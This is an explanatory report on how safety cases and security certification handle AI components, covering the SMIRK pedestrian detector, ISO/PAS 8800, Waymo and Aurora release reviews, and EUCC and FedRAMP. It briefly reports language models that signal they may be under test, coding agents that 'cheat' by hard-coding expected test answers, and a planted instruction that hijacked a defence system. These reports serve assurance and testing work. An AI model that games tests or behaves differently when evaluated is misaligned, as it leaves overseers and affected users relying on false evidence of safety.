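Borg and colleagues conclude that the detector and the runtime check together meet every requirement, but the 2.3% in the last row is more than twice the 1% that the written requirement permits. The team compared it with a limit of 3% instead. Without the runtime check, the detector passes that requirement easily but makes too many false detections, so neither version meets all four requirements. The mismatch between the limits may be a simple slip in the paperwork, but an independent assessor is meant to find such slips.

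### What the runtime check gets wrong

The check uses a second neural network, which compresses and then reconstructs each image. The network reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so a large error suggests that the image is unlike the training data. In that case, SMIRK does not brake. Within 80 metres, the check cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972.

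Nearly all the extra misses involve the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. Over all distances, the check raised misses of the male figure from 54 to 2,600 and misses of the female figure from 74 to 87. The training data contain nobody like the construction worker, so the most likely explanation is that the check rejects him because he looks unfamiliar. This is a basic weakness of the technique, since an unfamiliar object may well be a person. SMIRK's design makes the mistake worse, because once the check has rejected an object, the system keeps rejecting it regardless of what later images show.

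A test set loses some of its value each time it reveals a problem. The obvious remedy here is to add construction workers to the training data, but the team could then no longer use them to test how the system copes with people it has never encountered, and would need new verification data with another kind of person.

At the deployment stage, the team tested the whole braking system, SMIRK, in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations to cover every pairing of two conditions, such as a child and a fast car. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its original speed of 16 metres per second (58 km/h). The test still counts as a pass because the requirement is to start braking. In the 13 scenarios with simple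 shapes, the system never braked.

Several doubts remain even within the simulator. The verification set contains 208,884 images, but they come from only three human figures and two shapes in fewer than 1,900 scenarios, and consecutive images are nearly identical. The complete component missed the pedestrian in about 22% of the images where one was only partly in view. The evidence on ghost braking is weaker still. Simulated roads contain only what programmers put there, so SMIRK has never encountered a dog, a blowing plastic bag or a picture of a person on the back of a van. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They expect their requirements to carry over to real vehicles but think the work on data and deployment would change most.

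Researchers have since written safety cases for systems closer to real use. The studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed include a 2025 deployment safety case for AI-assisted diagnosis of prostate cancer.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 and learning assurance add

AMLAS covers only the learned component, and a carmaker also has to fit that component into its safety work on the rest of the vehicle. Two general standards already apply to that work. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when the system works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as when a working camera fails to pick out a person in dark clothes.

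ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both approaches to AI in road vehicles. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard. Like AMLAS, it covers requirements, data, testing and an assurance argument. It also covers some matters that the SMIRK case leaves out, including hardware faults in the computer that runs the network, errors in the software tools used to train it, and safety measures after release. Hardware faults matter because a flipped bit in memory can change a network's output without causing a crash or an error message. The specification also treats data as a possible source of faults, so before training, a team would look for gaps like the missing construction worker. It does not set a pass mark for a pedestrian detector.

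EASA's learning assurance serves a similar purpose in aviation. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements on the way down and tests on the way up. EASA draws learning assurance as a W, with data preparation, training and a first round of verification in the middle.

The second round is needed because the model installed on the aircraft is rarely identical to the one the developer trained. Engineers usually convert the trained model to run on the aircraft's hardware, often with less precise numbers, which can change its output. Evidence about the trained model then no longer fully applies, so the developer has to verify the converted model as well. The same is true for cars, and an assessor should ask which version produced each test result.

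EASA also asks for a bound on how much worse the model might perform on new data than in its tests. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a simple one. If a test has *n* independent samples, then with 95% confidence the true error rate is at most the observed rate plus √(ln 20 / (2*n*)). Treating every image in SMIRK's verification set as independent gives a margin of about 0.3 percentage points. Counting scenarios instead gives about 2.8 points, which is more than the 1% allowance for repeated misses. Even the larger figure is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that a planned grid of simulated scenarios is a random sample of real use. The bound is useful mainly because the developer has to define an independent test in order to calculate it. Showing that failures are very rare takes far more operation than any test set of this size provides.

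### Seven families of evidence

Most of the evidence for SMIRK comes from tests, with some from formal reviews in which engineers inspected the requirements and the data specification. Lee and colleagues sort the evidence in AI safety cases into seven families, and give criteria for judging the quality of each. Applied to a pedestrian detector, the families look like this:

| Family | What it can establish | How it fails |
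|---|---|---|
| Empirical (tests, user studies) | How often the detector misses people in the tested conditions | The tests leave out conditions that occur on the road |
| Comparative | Whether it does better than an older system or a human driver | The comparator is poor, or had a different task |
| Operational (logs, incident records) | How the released version behaves in traffic | Nobody records the failures, or the records come from an earlier version |
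| Model-based (risk calculations, simulations of uncertainty) | How detection errors, speed and driver reactions combine into a risk of injury | A false assumption produces a precise but wrong number |
| Formal (mathematical proof) | That a stated property holds for every input in a defined range | The property is too narrow, or the proof is about a model that differs from the installed software |
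| Expert-driven | Whether a hazard list or a requirement is reasonable where data are lacking | The experts share a blind spot or have an interest in the answer |
| Mechanistic (analysis of the network's internal workings) | Which features of an image lead to a detection | The explanation is plausible but incomplete |

Formal proof is the strongest evidence on this list where it applies, but engineers can prove very little about a detector. They can sometimes prove that no small change in brightness will alter the result for a given image. They cannot prove that the detector finds every pedestrian, because nobody can define mathematically which images contain one. Proof is more useful for the conventional parts around the network, for example to show that the brakes always receive a signal within a fixed time after a confirmed detection.

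Mechanistic evidence can instead help explain why a component behaves as it does. If SMIRK's developers wanted to know why their check rejects the construction worker, they could look at which parts of the image produce the large reconstruction error. If his clothes were the cause, they would know what data to collect, but they would still have to test whether the new data had solved the problem. Mechanistic evidence is still rare. In the review by Lee and colleagues, only six studies use it explicitly, compared with about forty that use tests and other empirical evidence.

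Using several families of evidence strengthens a case only if they are likely to fail for different reasons. A risk calculation based on detection rates from a simulator adds little to the simulator tests, since an unrealistic simulator would make both unreliable. Records from real roads would be a better check, although they exist only after release. Lee and colleagues found that no more than a tenth of the studies they reviewed connect their claims to monitoring in operation, and that many claim a system is "no worse" than another without establishing how safe the other is.

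### When there is no right answer

SMIRK's simulator records where every pedestrian stands, so the team can mark each detection right or wrong. Developers who build on a general-purpose language model often can't do this. For example, if their software drafts notes after medical consultations, two good doctors would write different notes about the same patient, and both might be fine. The developers can still check some things, such as whether the note includes an allergy the patient mentioned. They can therefore write pass-or-fail tests for the worst errors and look for another kind of evidence about the rest.

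Lee and colleagues suggest comparing the system with the current process and arguing that the new process is at least as safe. To support this claim, a developer can measure whether the system gives stable answers when someone rewords the question, how well it does on tasks that matter for safety, and how it holds up when people or other AI systems try to make it fail. The developer also decides in advance how much worse than the current process the new one may be. The data must then show, with a stated level of confidence, that the difference is smaller than this margin.

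Lee and colleagues tried the approach on a system for evaluating government tenders. Normally two officials score each bid independently. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one official, working from the bid and the scoring rules. The team did not train it on past decisions, because it might then have agreed with the officials simply by copying earlier scores. On 200 synthetic tenders, pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and pairs of one human and GPT-4o were inconsistent 2.8% of the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the system.

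The numbers support a weaker conclusion. The team compared the 2.8% inconsistency rate with a 5% limit, but in their method the limit applies to the difference between the two processes. If each tender counts as one independent result, a rough 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 3.5 percentage points better to 3.1 points worse. That interval is within a five-point margin, but the margin would let inconsistency rise from 3% to 8%, which few procurement officials would call "no worse".

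The claim also covers more than consistency. Two reviewers who both favour well-known suppliers will agree with each other while treating other suppliers unfairly. The team also measured fairness and the quality of the written justifications, but reports figures only for inconsistency. A better test would include bids with planted errors, such as a missing insurance certificate, so that at least some of the correct answers were known.

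Some recent language models generate reasoning text that says they may be in a test. This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

### Agents that call tools

An agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as databases or email. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers relevant to validating such systems and argues that developers must test the whole sequence of actions. For example, a clinical agent might base a sensible-looking recommendation on an out-of-date laboratory result, and a doctor who saw only the recommendation would find nothing wrong.

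Good test results for each part of a system are weak evidence that the whole system works. If an agent takes 20 steps, gets each one right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will complete the task correctly about 82% of the time. Real agents can sometimes notice and repair an error, but they can also carry a wrong assumption from one step to the next. An agent may also take a different sequence of steps on each run from the same starting point, so a single success proves little. The developer has to repeat each test and decide in advance how much variation is acceptable.

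The agent's correct behavior is also hard to specify exactly. Mirto and colleagues give the example of an agent that refers high-risk patients to a clinician and closes low-risk cases by itself. A requirement such as "escalate when appropriate" is too vague to test. If the agent refers too few patients, it will miss some who need help, and if it refers too many, the clinicians may stop paying attention. A developer therefore needs limits on both missed patients and the number of referrals, much as SMIRK's developers needed limits on both missed pedestrians and ghost braking. The limit on referrals depends on how many a busy clinician can review properly.

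Some rules apply to any sequence of steps the agent takes. One might be that the agent never closes a case while a test result is outstanding. To check this, the developer needs a record of what information the agent had at each step, what it did, which tool it used, and when it handed over to a person. Software can then search thousands of these records for violations.

It is better still if the agent can't break the rule at all. Lee and colleagues distinguish limits that engineers build around a model from limits that depend on the model's own behaviour. If the hospital's database blocks the agent from closing a case with a result outstanding, an assessor can inspect and test the database like any other software. If the only safeguard is that the model has learned not to close such cases, the assessor has to rely on tests of the model, and an unusual request may still lead it to close one.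 But the agent must be allowed to close some cases, and assessors still need to check whether it closes the right ones by testing it and comparing its decisions with those of the clinicians who did the job before.

Developers can find many benchmarks for agents but very few worked examples of how to get from a benchmark score to a claim that an agent is safe to use. Of the 262 papers, 105 are mainly about whether agents behave correctly and only 14 about whether evidence stays valid over time. About two-thirds used simulated environments. None of the 105 papers on behaviour contributed a structured safety argument, and neither did any of the 47 on systems with several agents. These counts depend on one reviewer's selection and measure the amount of research, not its quality.

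## What do development teams accept as evidence in practice?

The developers of SMIRK published their entire safety case, but companies rarely do this for products they sell. Outsiders know about everyday practice mainly from papers by a few makers of driverless vehicles and from interviews with engineers, which are hard to get. Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024) spoke to only five people for *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*. They found that practitioners often talk candidly about the risks of AI, but that many of the researchers' industrial partners would not do so on the record. A medical device maker took part only after the researchers signed a non-disclosure agreement and let it approve their account.

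### Four ways to establish trust

The broadest recent study is *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026). In March and April 2026, the researchers interviewed 18 senior practitioners about generative AI in telecoms, defence, cars, aviation, banking, energy, government and business software. Some use it to write software and others build it into products, and the study does not strictly separate the two. It is therefore better evidence of how firms reason about trust than of what goes into a particular safety case.

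The interviewees largely agree that a trustworthy system does what it should, does so consistently, and does nothing else. They establish this in four ways, and many firms combine several.

Some firms measure outcomes. A development lead at a company that plans airline crew schedules pointed out that airlines relied on opaque optimisation software long before generative AI, and that thousands of crew members look at every plan and complain if it seems wrong. Measuring outcomes works best when feedback is fast. A poor decision during a disrupted day of flying becomes apparent within seconds, but a poor monthly plan may take weeks. A retail bank in the study also measures outcomes, and requires a person to approve what the AI suggests. The approach is inadequate when failures go unnoticed or a single failure would be catastrophic, so it cannot be the main evidence for a pedestrian detector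 before launch.

Other firms rely on a disciplined process of staged tests, quality gates and risk analysis. A consultant on autonomous underwater vehicles said his customers in the energy industry want to press a button and have the vehicle carry out a mission. He breaks this goal into about 250 parts and tests each one before combining them. On one project, engineers gave a vehicle more autonomy without first repeating the controlled test cycle. In a later test, still in a controlled environment, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its kill switch. The consultant blamed the skipped tests, not autonomy itself. The incident also shows that this kind of evidence can fail when a system changes, since the earlier results were genuine but came from a less autonomous vehicle.

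Process discipline also depends on tests that measure the right thing. One interviewee from a software services company checks whether AI agents "cheat" by writing code that returns the expected test answers without solving the problem. Another worries that the benchmark questions may have been in a model's training data. A telecoms architect wants one AI system to write the code and another to check it, for much the same reason that companies don't let programmers be the only testers of their own work.

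An architect at a defence surveillance firm accepts that a generative model's output will vary, and asks that its errors stay within statistical bounds. He would let an agent try a hundred times if it reached an acceptable answer quickly enough. But repeated attempts help only if there is a way to recognise an acceptable answer, and there is little time for them when a car is approaching a pedestrian. His customers, who buy equipment for armed forces, struggle to say what error rate they would accept. Statistical bounds are weak evidence of resistance to deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for the rare input that fails. In an internal test, a planted instruction made the firm's system talk about puppies instead of ships, and the only remedy was a full reset that erased everything the system had learned.

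The last approach is containment, in which teams treat the model as untrustworthy and build protection around it. The head of a government digital platform never gives a language model citizens' unmasked personal data. The defence firm keeps its facts in a conventional data layer and uses the model only to interpret them. Such barriers are expensive, and each protects against a particular kind of harm. For example, masking personal data prevents a leak but doesn't make the model's answer correct.

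In the safety-critical and regulated firms, Bosch and colleagues found mainly process discipline and containment, along with deliberate limits on what the AI may do. The categories are loose, and the study uses the defence firm as an example of three of them. The researchers used a language model to help summarise and code the interviews, though they checked its summaries and took quotations from the transcripts. They report no figure for how often different researchers coded the same interview alike. Few of the interviewees work in compliance or law, so the study is a better guide to what convinces engineers than to what convinces the people who have to defend the evidence to a regulator.

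### One failure in 100 million hours

A software architect for driver-assistance systems told Bosch and colleagues that his target is one failure in 100 million hours. A developer can't show this by driving, because 95% confidence would require about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34 years for a thousand cars driving day and night. The software would also have to stay the same throughout.

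Engineers usually meet such targets by combining parts that fail independently. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and the misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million encounters. Independence is difficult to justify when a component is learned. A child stepping out from behind a parked van may be hard for both sensors to detect, and the software that combines their signals may have learned to ignore one sensor when its signal is needed.

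The architect is involved in work on ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, so he knows the available methods well. He said the field lacks the tools and methods to make an assurance case for such a system. "We don't have trustworthiness at all, actually," he added, making an exception for very limited uses. This is one person's judgement, and the study may not have included carmakers with better methods. But it is consistent with the SMIRK case, where the developers never tied their accuracy target to a rate of injury.

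His response is to plan the evidence over the next four or five releases instead of trying to complete it for one. A team might, for example, use the first release to collect data on how often drivers have to intervene at night, then use those data to justify a wider operating domain two releases later. This is sensible, since some evidence exists only after cars are on the road. But the data come from software that the team will have replaced by the time it needs them. A plan to collect evidence also does not show that today's release is safe, so the first release needs a narrower claim that the existing evidence can already support, such as one that relies on an attentive driver.

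### Evidence put together for the audit

Developers often have more evidence than they can organize. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) reports interviews with 14 practitioners in the EU between April and December 2025. Ten worked with data or models, many of them in finance, and four had legal or compliance roles in the audit industry. The interviews covered data quality under the EU's data protection law and AI Act, and participants responded to short scenarios, such as preparing for an audit.

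Participants could usually produce accuracy checks and some bias tests, but they struggled to connect these to the data behind a particular model. One engineer could show "what we tested last month, not what happened in every step". A data scientist at a bank joked that tracing a dataset from its source to the final model would mean chasing five teams and seven tools. He also spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report that translated the technical work into plain language. Some teams diagrammed where their data came from only after something had gone wrong.

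These gaps would weaken a safety case too. Without the development log that AMLAS requires, engineers have to reconstruct their reasons from memory, when they already know which choices worked. Their version-control tools record what changed in the data or the model, but not why.

Responsibility was also unclear. In one company, the data team thought the lawyers were reviewing certain procedures, while the lawyers thought the data team was in control of them. A compliance specialist described teams that, once the lawyers had approved the initial design, felt free to do as they liked until the next major review.

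Wang and Groth recruited participants mainly through professional contacts and events, and could not check the answers against company records. Most participants worked for large companies, and none made vehicles or aircraft. Teams with a long tradition of safety engineering may keep better records. But people who agree to discuss compliance probably have less to hide than those who refuse.

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people who worked on critical systems with learned components, mostly for cars and telecoms. Six said they lacked requirements for how varied or complete the training data should be. One asked how much of it should show darkness, rain or snow. Five found little help in the safety standards their companies used. ISO/PAS 8800 has since given carmakers a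 process for specifying data, but each developer still has to decide how much of the data should show conditions such as darkness.

Some teams in that study had based most of their safety argument on a conventional monitor that checks the learned component's output. One developer objected that the monitor and the model should provide safety together. SMIRK's runtime check, which rejected the construction worker, supports this objection. Another interviewee could not examine a model's failures, because the supplier treated its workings as a trade secret. A carmaker in that position can test the component from the outside but has to rely on the supplier's account of the training data.

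The most basic failure is not knowing that a system contains machine learning. A security expert told Crabtree and colleagues about a braking system with roughly 18 to 23 sensors, all augmented by machine learning. The safety engineers who had to sign it off believed the vehicle contained no machine learning. The story is second-hand and may be unusual, but nobody will ask for training data or robustness tests for a part they think is an ordinary sensor.

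### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has described its release decisions in some detail. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, all of them at Waymo, list twelve criteria that the company applies to each candidate release:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse, and the measures against them |
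| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from those that have not |
| Collision avoidance testing | Simulated conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
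| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often the team still discovers new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, judged by the worst plausible outcome |
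| Risk management | Whether the company reviews and resolves known risks on time |
| Field safety | Problems in the operating fleet, with the option of suspending the service |

Several of these criteria would apply to a pedestrian who steps into the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo tests collision avoidance by running the candidate software through a fixed set of simulated scenarios and recording collisions and serious injuries. The reference driver is sober and always has their eyes on the conflict, which is a harder standard than an average driver. But Waymo scores the scenarios in groups, so a release can do worse than the reference driver with one kind of pedestrian and still pass if it does better with others. The criterion for vulnerable road users is partly a safeguard against this, because analysts look at notable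 individual events as well as the totals.

Senior staff at Waymo weigh the twelve results together, without adding them up or giving any criterion an automatic veto. They do this because, Favarò and colleagues say, nobody can yet calculate a single figure for the total risk of such a complex system. Waymo has worked this way since at least 2020, when *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* called for expert judgement on all the signals and a delay if they did not establish readiness. Judgement can catch a problem that no metric covers, and single events have blocked entire deployments. Because the decision rests on judgement, an outsider who knew all twelve results could not work out what it should have been.

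Waymo limits this discretion in two ways. It sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax a limit after a disappointing result. It also divides the decision among three levels. The expert in charge of each method reports on the release, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides.

The board also decides the terms of the release. It can exclude dense fog from the operating domain, introduce the software to a few cars at a time, cap the fleet's total mileage, or allow fewer miles in a city where the system is less proven. A mileage cap limits the damage if the predictions are wrong. If Waymo expected one serious collision per 10 million miles and the true rate was five times higher, the expected number of serious collisions under a cap of 1 million miles would still be only 0.5. The cap doesn't reduce the risk that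 each passing car poses to a pedestrian.

Waymo uses its safety case, unlike its release review, to argue that the twelve criteria are reasonable, that the methods behind them work, and that a release that goes through the process properly will be free from unreasonable risk. It can therefore keep much of the argument when the software changes. But a sound argument for the process doesn't show that a particular release met its targets, so an assessor would have to check that separately.

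Favarò and colleagues publish the criteria without the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators should agree on which metrics to use before they agree on minimum values. That is a fair reason not to treat Waymo's targets as an industry standard, but a weaker reason to keep them private, because without them readers cannot tell how demanding any of the criteria are. Waymo does publish comparisons between its crash record and that of human drivers, so outsiders can judge its past performance better than the evidence for its next release.

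### Closed claims at Aurora

Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, has published the claims of its safety case as a general framework. The top-level claims are that the truck drives proficiently, fails safely, continuously improves and withstands threats, and that the company is trustworthy. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025*, the company selects the claims that apply to each use. A truck with a trained operator on board needs claims about the operator's training and ability to take control. For a truck without an operator, Aurora replaces those claims with others about driverless operation.

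Aurora asks for two kinds of evidence. Product evidence includes specifications and test results, and process evidence, such as an internal audit, shows that the team produced those results with enough rigour and independence. When a requirement passes its tests, the team attaches the evidence and closes the claim. Aurora had to complete the safety case before beginning driverless operation, and has since reported closing safety cases for several driverless releases.

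A safety case can be closed even if some requirements failed. When a requirement fails, the team can fix the problem or reduce the risk, or the Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, can accept the risk. Accepting risks is normal in safety engineering, but it makes the accepted failures some of the most important evidence in the case. An assessor would want to know how many there were and why the board accepted them. Aurora says it also considers business and legal risks in its release process, so the same leaders may face commercial pressure when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

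The safety report says that Aurora sets an acceptable level of performance before launch, but its account of the release decision does not give the level. The report does say that Aurora recreated fatal crashes from 2018 to 2022 that involved human-driven heavy trucks on its route between Dallas and Houston. In 29 of them, Aurora's system could have been driving the truck that started the collision, and in simulation it would have prevented all 29.

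This is useful evidence that the system avoids some deadly human mistakes, such as inattention, but it has two weaknesses as a measure of overall safety. Even if the simulations were perfect and the crashes a random sample, 29 successes out of 29 would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 10% in such situations. The sample also contains only crashes that people caused. A driverless truck might make mistakes that people never would, such as braking for a shadow, and no collection of human crashes can show how often.

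Aurora creates its own data for some rare situations. Its trucks seldom encounter pedestrians on the highway, so the company stages encounters on a test track, including some with people lying across the lane in different positions. These tests can show whether the system detects a person in the road, although actors on a track may look and behave differently from someone who has just been in a crash.

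### What outsiders have reviewed

At Waymo, staff who did not develop the company's safety methods write its safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. Waymo (2025) reports that it also brought in an outside auditor, the German testing and certification company TÜV SÜD, which examined its policies for creating claims and finding evidence, and interviewed employees to check that they follow those policies. TÜV SÜD concluded that the programme meets ISO 15026-2, the international standard for assurance cases, and an industry guide to assessing safety cases. It also spent several days on site for a separate audit of the staff who assist the cars remotely.

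An audit like this can establish that Waymo builds its safety case methodically. But in its account of the audit, Waymo does not say that TÜV SÜD repeated any simulations, judged the numerical targets, or decided whether a release was safe enough. State regulators provide a different kind of outside check. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a wider operating domain for Waymo's driverless service on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's filing with the state's utilities regulator.

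An independent audit of Aurora also concentrated on the organisation. The auditors interviewed staff up to the chief executive about safety expertise, policies and culture, according to Fleet News Daily's *Independent Audit Recognizes Aurora's High Commitment to Self-Driving Safety*. Aurora also has an advisory board of outside safety experts who can challenge its reasoning, but Aurora says its own Safety Review Board makes the final decision on a release.

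Torc, another developer of driverless trucks, describes a broader review in which a third party assesses the framework of its safety case, whether the arguments are sufficient, and the quality of the evidence for each claim. This comes closer to the independent assessment that nuclear operators arrange, provided that the assessor can see the underlying results and is free to report an unfavourable conclusion. In October 2024, Gatik, which runs short-haul delivery trucks, announced an outside audit of its driverless safety case and promised to publish the findings (Tech Brew, 2024). Publication matters because the developer usually chooses the auditor and defines the task, so readers need to know what the auditor examined to judge how much weight a favourable result deserves.

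## How does security certification treat AI components?

Products with learned components now go through some security certification schemes, but the certificates mostly concern the conventional software and hardware around the model. Under the EU's scheme for digital products, an independent laboratory tries to break into the product, a separate body decides whether to certify it, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes the result. Smart cards and payment terminals get this kind of outside testing, which driverless vehicles mostly lack. Other schemes cover cloud services and factory equipment.

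### Why security evidence expires

Safety evidence mainly concerns faults and accidents in a described environment, such as a pedestrian detector missing someone in fog. An attacker, however, deliberately searches for the detector's weaknesses, so a failure rate from ordinary driving reveals little about security. Suppose each manipulated image has a one in 1,000 chance of fooling the detector. An attacker who tries 1,000 independent images on a copy of the model has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and may then be able to use it against every car with the same software.

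A product can also become easier to attack after its test without changing, because someone has published a new method or a better tool. Safety evidence can go out of date in a similar way without anyone trying to defeat the system, for instance when electric scooters appear on roads where the detector has only encountered bicycles.

Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations* that companies often adopt protective measures without a specific threat in mind because they can't predict what attackers will do. Recent standards also require companies to reassess security risks continuously, which can produce new evidence throughout a product's life.

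### Common Criteria and the EUCC

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of digital products. An evaluation starts from the security target, a document in which the vendor describes the product's intended use, the threats it faces and the functions that counter them. For familiar products, such as passport chips, a "protection profile" sets out most of this in advance. Otherwise the vendor can specify the requirements itself, as ENISA's *EUCC* explains. A certificate therefore covers only what the security target includes. A camera could be certified for its encrypted storage even if nobody has tested its image recognition.

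The EU's version of the scheme, the EUCC, has applied since February 2025. According to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*, the older national schemes in the EU have not been allowed to issue new certificates since March 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which set up the EUCC, rules out self-assessment. An accredited laboratory examines the vendor's evidence and tests the product, and a certification body independent of the laboratory issues the certificate, for at most five years. The laboratory looks for vulnerabilities at one of five levels. The top two are for products, such as payment terminals, that must resist skilled attackers.

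A vendor that changes a certified product and wants to keep the certificate must send the certification body an impact analysis report that describes the changes, identifies the evidence they affect and gives a conclusion for each. The certification body then decides whether the change is minor or major. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), a change is minor if it does not adversely affect the assurance in the certificate, and major if it may. After a minor change, the certificate remains valid, with a maintenance report. A major change requires re-evaluation, although the laboratory can reuse earlier results that still apply. Several minor changes can together count as a major one.

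By these definitions, retraining a learned component that performs a security function would usually be a major change. The developer of a face-recognition gate, for example, can rarely rule out that the retrained version will be easier to fool, and that possibility is enough to make the change major. If the component is outside the part of the product that the laboratory evaluated, retraining may not affect the certificate.

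A change that fixes an exploitable vulnerability is also major, so a vendor might have to choose between patching its product and keeping it certified. To avoid this, the vendor can have its patching procedure assessed along with the product. The European Commission's consolidated rules (2025) then allow the vendor to release a patch for a critical vulnerability while the laboratory re-evaluates the product, if the laboratory receives the patch within five working days.

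The EUCC does not exclude AI, but it lists no protection profile or evaluation method for learned components. The 2025 amendment recommends profiles for passports, tachographs, payment terminals and secure chips, among others. The gap matters most at the top two levels, where certification normally requires an evaluation method specific to the product type. At lower levels, a vendor can write its own security target for an AI-enabled product, but the vendor and the laboratory must then work out how to test the learned component.

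An international set of Common Criteria requirements for phones that unlock with a fingerprint or a face covers how often they accept the wrong person, and can include attempts to fool the sensor with a fake finger or mask. Modern face recognition is learned from data, so evaluators already test one kind of learned component against attackers. They can do so because the task is narrow and it is obvious when the phone unlocks for the wrong person.

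A certificate could also help a developer comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a high-risk system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme meets the Act's cybersecurity requirement, but only as far as the certificate covers that requirement. The requirement includes protection, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. If a certificate for the face-recognition gate covered only encryption and passwords, the developer would need other evidence to show protection against either attack.

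### FedRAMP and its 20x reform

FedRAMP is the US government programme that certifies the security of cloud services for federal agencies. Certification does not mean that the whole government has accepted the risk, and each agency still decides whether to use the service. The older certification route, Rev5, is based on a long catalogue of security controls, while the newer 20x relies more on measurable and automated evidence. In June 2026, FedRAMP announced that 20x was no longer a pilot (*Propelling Change*, 2026). According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the programme will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027.

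FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists outcomes for a 20x provider to demonstrate. For example, automated tests must check changes throughout deployment, each user or device must be able to reach only the resources it needs, and the provider must monitor third-party software for vulnerabilities. In three of the four certification classes, B to D, an independent assessor recognised by FedRAMP, or very occasionally FedRAMP itself, must test the service at least once a year. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires evidence that each measure is in place and works. For a firewall, an assessor would check both how the provider configures it and whether it blocks traffic. The assessor must not rely on documents or screenshots alone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the rules also require providers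 to submit quarterly reports.

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes into four types and gives AI examples for two of them:

| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches and bug fixes | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal customer data to new services | Notify within 10 business days after finishing |
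| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that trains on federal customer data | Notify at least 30 business days before starting and again at least 10 before; notify within 5 after finishing and within 5 after verification |
| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service from class B to class C | Undergo a new assessment |

Under FedRAMP, the provider classifies its own changes, whereas under the EUCC the certification body decides. The provider must keep records of its reasoning for FedRAMP to inspect. In an emergency, it can make even a transformative change before completing the notices and assessment.

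The AI examples depend on what happens to federal data, not on how the model behaves. Suppose an agency uses an approved AI service to summarise disability claims, and the provider adds a new model and makes it the default. If the new model leaves out medical evidence more often, the summaries could harm claimants even though no data has gone anywhere new. The switch would probably still count as an adaptive change, and the agency might not hear of it until two weeks later.

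Large AI services already go through this process. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had received 20x authorisation at the Moderate level, and that it would use change notifications to add features. FedRAMP had put ChatGPT Enterprise on a priority list, partly because of its guaranteed data separation and demand from agencies. The authorisation is good evidence about how OpenAI protects agencies' data. The indicators for access, logging, change management and the supply chain do not measure the accuracy of a model's answers, so the agency with the disability claims would have to test that itself.

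### Industrial equipment and IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a family of standards for control systems in factories, power stations and similar plants. Its requirements depend on the attacker the owner expects. Security level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 against attackers with specialist skills, large resources and strong motivation. The owner divides the plant into zones, sets a target level for each and controls the traffic between them.

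A component maker usually needs evidence under two parts of the standard. Part 4-1 covers the development process, including threat modelling, security testing and vulnerability handling. Part 4-2 lists technical functions, such as authenticating users and protecting software against unauthorised changes. Under certification schemes such as ISASecure, an accredited certifier audits the process and evaluates the product.

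Part 4-1 of the standard requires the developer to test security updates, check that they do not cause new problems and deliver them promptly. The standard does not have the EUCC's legal division into minor and major changes, and the certification scheme decides whether a new version needs a fresh evaluation. The developer normally has to analyse the effect of the change, and the certifier may reuse results for the unaffected parts.

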